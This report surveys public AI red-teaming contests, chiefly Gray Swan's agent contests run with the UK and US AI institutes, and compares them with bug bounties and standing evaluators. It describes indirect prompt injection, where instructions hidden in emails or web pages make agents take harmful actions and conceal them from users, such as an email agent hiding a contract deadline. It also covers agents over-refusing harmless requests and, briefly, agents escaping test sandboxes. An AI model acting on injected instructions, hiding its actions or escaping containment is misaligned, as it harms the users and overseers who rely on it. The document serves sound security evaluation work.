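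*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (May 2026) used AgentDojo as its main test for 13 models. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (October 2026), a developer's report on a new model, used a version of AgentDojo in which another language model writes the attacks and revises each one up to six times. Researchers can therefore keep AgentDojo's tasks and replace its attacks, whereas Cybench's exercises have fixed solutions.

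SafeBench's effect on this research is uncertain. AgentDojo came out in 2024, before the competition closed, and its developers may have built it regardless of the prize. The award probably brought it more attention, but nobody has measured how much.

### Contests to break AI systems

Public red-teaming contests became prominent in 2023, when visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference tried to make language models misbehave. Since 2024, Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run online contests with cash prizes. It also tests models privately for their developers.

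| | Autumn 2024 | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $40,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 100,000 | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Not given | More than 60,000 | 8,648 |

The first contest, which Gray Swan says attracted 631 participants, was mainly about chatbots. Entrants broke some openly available Chinese models within minutes. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn (2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*) that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but that skilled entrants could usually break them within about a day.

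The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sponsored the 2025 contest on AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that the contest lasted a month and tested whether agents followed their operators' policies under attack. Gray Swan (2025) announced in April that the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would join the UK institute in judging entries.

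Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* contest offered prizes for more than the number of successful attacks. It set aside $10,000 for people who found harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused, much as DARPA's judges had penalised excessive caution in 2007. Another $5,000 went to newcomers, with $100 each for the first 50 to succeed. The ten entrants with the most successful attacks could also get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI, so the contest served partly as recruitment.

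The final ranking was less informative than the attacks themselves. The top five entrants on Gray Swan's leaderboard all had 924 successes, and speed decided their order. Since 924 is exactly 42 for each of the 22 models, they had probably succeeded at everything that counted towards the ranking. If so, every model failed every one of those tests, and the ranking could not show how much more the best attackers might have achieved.

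### The contest with CAISI

In late 2025 Gray Swan held a three-week contest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a hostile instruction in something the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. AISI and several AI developers sponsored it. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US agency helped design the analysis and will use the data to improve its tests.

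*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with 464 participants. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use business software, write code or operate a computer screen. To win credit, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide this from its user. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an email-sorting agent mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

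Most scenarios used two judges. The first was software that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The second scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and an attack had to score above 7 on each. The first check is much like replaying an attack in the Cyber Grand Challenge. The second depends more on judgement, and the organisers based its threshold on experience from earlier contests without testing it on this one.

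Attacks succeeded at least once against all 13 models. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack, so a buyer cannot rely on a capability ranking to choose a secure model.

### What the success rates mean

Even if only 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed, a system has little protection against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 139 attempts at that rate, and within eight at 8.5 per cent. But people learn from earlier failures, so a skilled attacker might need fewer.

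Dziemian and colleagues go too far in considering their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks of this kind. They reason that entrants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers do usually know less, but the percentages average the attempts of experts and beginners, and a determined expert would probably do better than the average. The contest also allowed only one hostile message per attempt, whereas a real attacker might be able to send several.

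Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates, but only when the differences are large. The organisers gave the models random false names so that entrants could not pick favourites, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. However, a few skilled entrants strongly influenced the results, and people could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another. These effects alone are unlikely to explain the 17-fold difference between the best and worst models, but they could easily change the order of models with similar rates.

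The tested models also differed from the products people use. The organisers turned off step-by-step reasoning in 10 of the 13 models so that those without it would not be at a disadvantage. This made the comparison fairer but less useful to someone whose agent normally reasons before it acts.

Some of the 8,648 successful attacks exploit the same weakness. The organisers removed exact duplicates for each model and scenario, but counted an attack with slightly different wording as new. The Cyber Grand Challenge qualifier avoided this problem by accepting only one proof per program. In the agent contest, successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate until the end. This could mean that many weaknesses remained, or that entrants kept finding new versions of the same ones.

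Later testing partly supports the second explanation. Some types of attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models. CAISI adds that attacks that beat the more secure models were particularly likely to work on the less secure ones, but not the reverse. A developer can therefore learn something about its own model from attacks on a competitor's, especially a more secure one.

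### How quickly the results date

The study's results were already several months old when it appeared in March 2026, and developers have since released new generations of models. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Security tests have the additional problem that attackers adapt, so a defence that stops every attack in an old collection may fail against a new one.

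Gray Swan repeats its contest with new scenarios and current models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. In October 2026 Gray Swan started its largest contest so far, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It released new scenarios each week until 2 November.

Finding enough capable attackers may become harder than finding sponsors. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for misleading chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company's online community has about 15,000 members, but he said the number would be falling if Gray Swan had not worked to keep them involved. The company has added beginners' exercises and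 training certificates. If skilled attackers became scarcer, fewer successful attacks would not necessarily mean the models had become safer.

Old attacks remain useful for comparing models over time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 19 contests and publishes results for new models as companies release them. In November 2026 it reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4 per cent of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 5.7 per cent of the time. Gray Swan publishes its methods but keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company's measurements.

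### Paying defenders and judging open-ended reports

Amazon held a contest in 2025 that paid both attackers and defenders. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), some teams built automated systems to make AI coding models produce unsafe output, while others tried to protect the models without making them less useful. Automated tools and human experts assessed the results, and defenders lost credit for blocking too much.

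Every team on both sides received $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud credits before any prizes. The winners received another $250,000 and the runners-up $100,000. As in DARPA's later challenges, much of the money supported teams whether or not they won.

OpenAI used a more open-ended format for its gpt-oss models, inviting people to report problems they had found. Durner, a participant, says that the contest drew more than 600 submissions and that organisers and judges from leading AI companies volunteered their time. Such a contest can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a list of scenarios. But software cannot easily judge whether an unfamiliar kind of failure matters, so the number of expert judges limits how many reports a contest can handle.

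### Government contests and the alternatives

AISI and CAISI have so far mostly supported contests run by a private company. They get attack data from hundreds of people without recruiting the entrants or operating the platform. The prizes also cost little, at less than $5 per successful attack in both 2025 contests, though this excludes the cost of building the scenarios and running the models.

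Governments have also proposed contests. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes a hackathon to test AI systems, and the AI Grand Challenges bill in Congress would create federal prizes. In Britain, the research agency ARIA has included a competitive arena in its Scaling Trust programme. Each would have to offer something that existing contests, bug bounties and permanent evaluators do not.

Public funding could make these contests more independent. The developers of some of the tested models helped pay for the late-2025 contest, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the study. Anthropic had the best-performing model and Google had the worst, and no Google staff were co-authors. The false model names and automatic checks left little room for favouritism, and the study reported failures by every sponsor's models. But companies can stop paying for a contest whose results embarrass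 them. A public sponsor could commit to several rounds in advance and include models whose developers would rather not take part.

Bug bounties are less suited to comparing different companies' products. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000, about as much as the entire prize fund of the spring 2025 contest. A high reward gives a skilled researcher a reason to spend months on a single flaw, which a three-week contest with many small prizes does not. However, the company decides which flaws qualify, and its competitors' products do not undergo the same test.

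Permanent evaluators can compare many models without waiting for the next contest. FAR AI, which had organised the Inverse Scaling Prize, started a public security ranking in July 2026. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports a hundredfold difference between the safeguards of leading models. CAISI has found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones. These evaluators keep their staff and methods from one model to the next, but a small team may miss attacks that hundreds of outsiders would find.

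| | Repeated contests | Permanent bounties | Permanent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $40,000 to $300,000 in prizes per contest, plus running costs | A reward for each flaw, up to nearly $172,000 at OpenAI | Staff and computing, whether or not they find anything |
| Continuity | A few weeks at a time, in new rounds | Open all the time | Can test each new model |
| Access to models | Usually the protected versions | Whatever the company allows | Can include private access and riskier tests |
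| Independence | Depends on sponsors, often the developers | The developer sets the rules and pays | Greatest for public bodies, though they may need developers' cooperation |

Access may be the main limit on what a public contest can test. Gray Swan's public contests use models with their safeguards in place, inside simulated environments. People who test models without these safeguards for the company must pass vetting and sign confidentiality agreements. Few organisers would want thousands of strangers to test a model with the live internet access that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5.

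Gray Swan has to watch for agents that escape the simulated environments. It checks the environments for ways out, has other testers do the same, and monitors agents during the contest. A human participant must direct each agent, and Kahn reports that the company bars anyone who ignores an agent doing something it should not.
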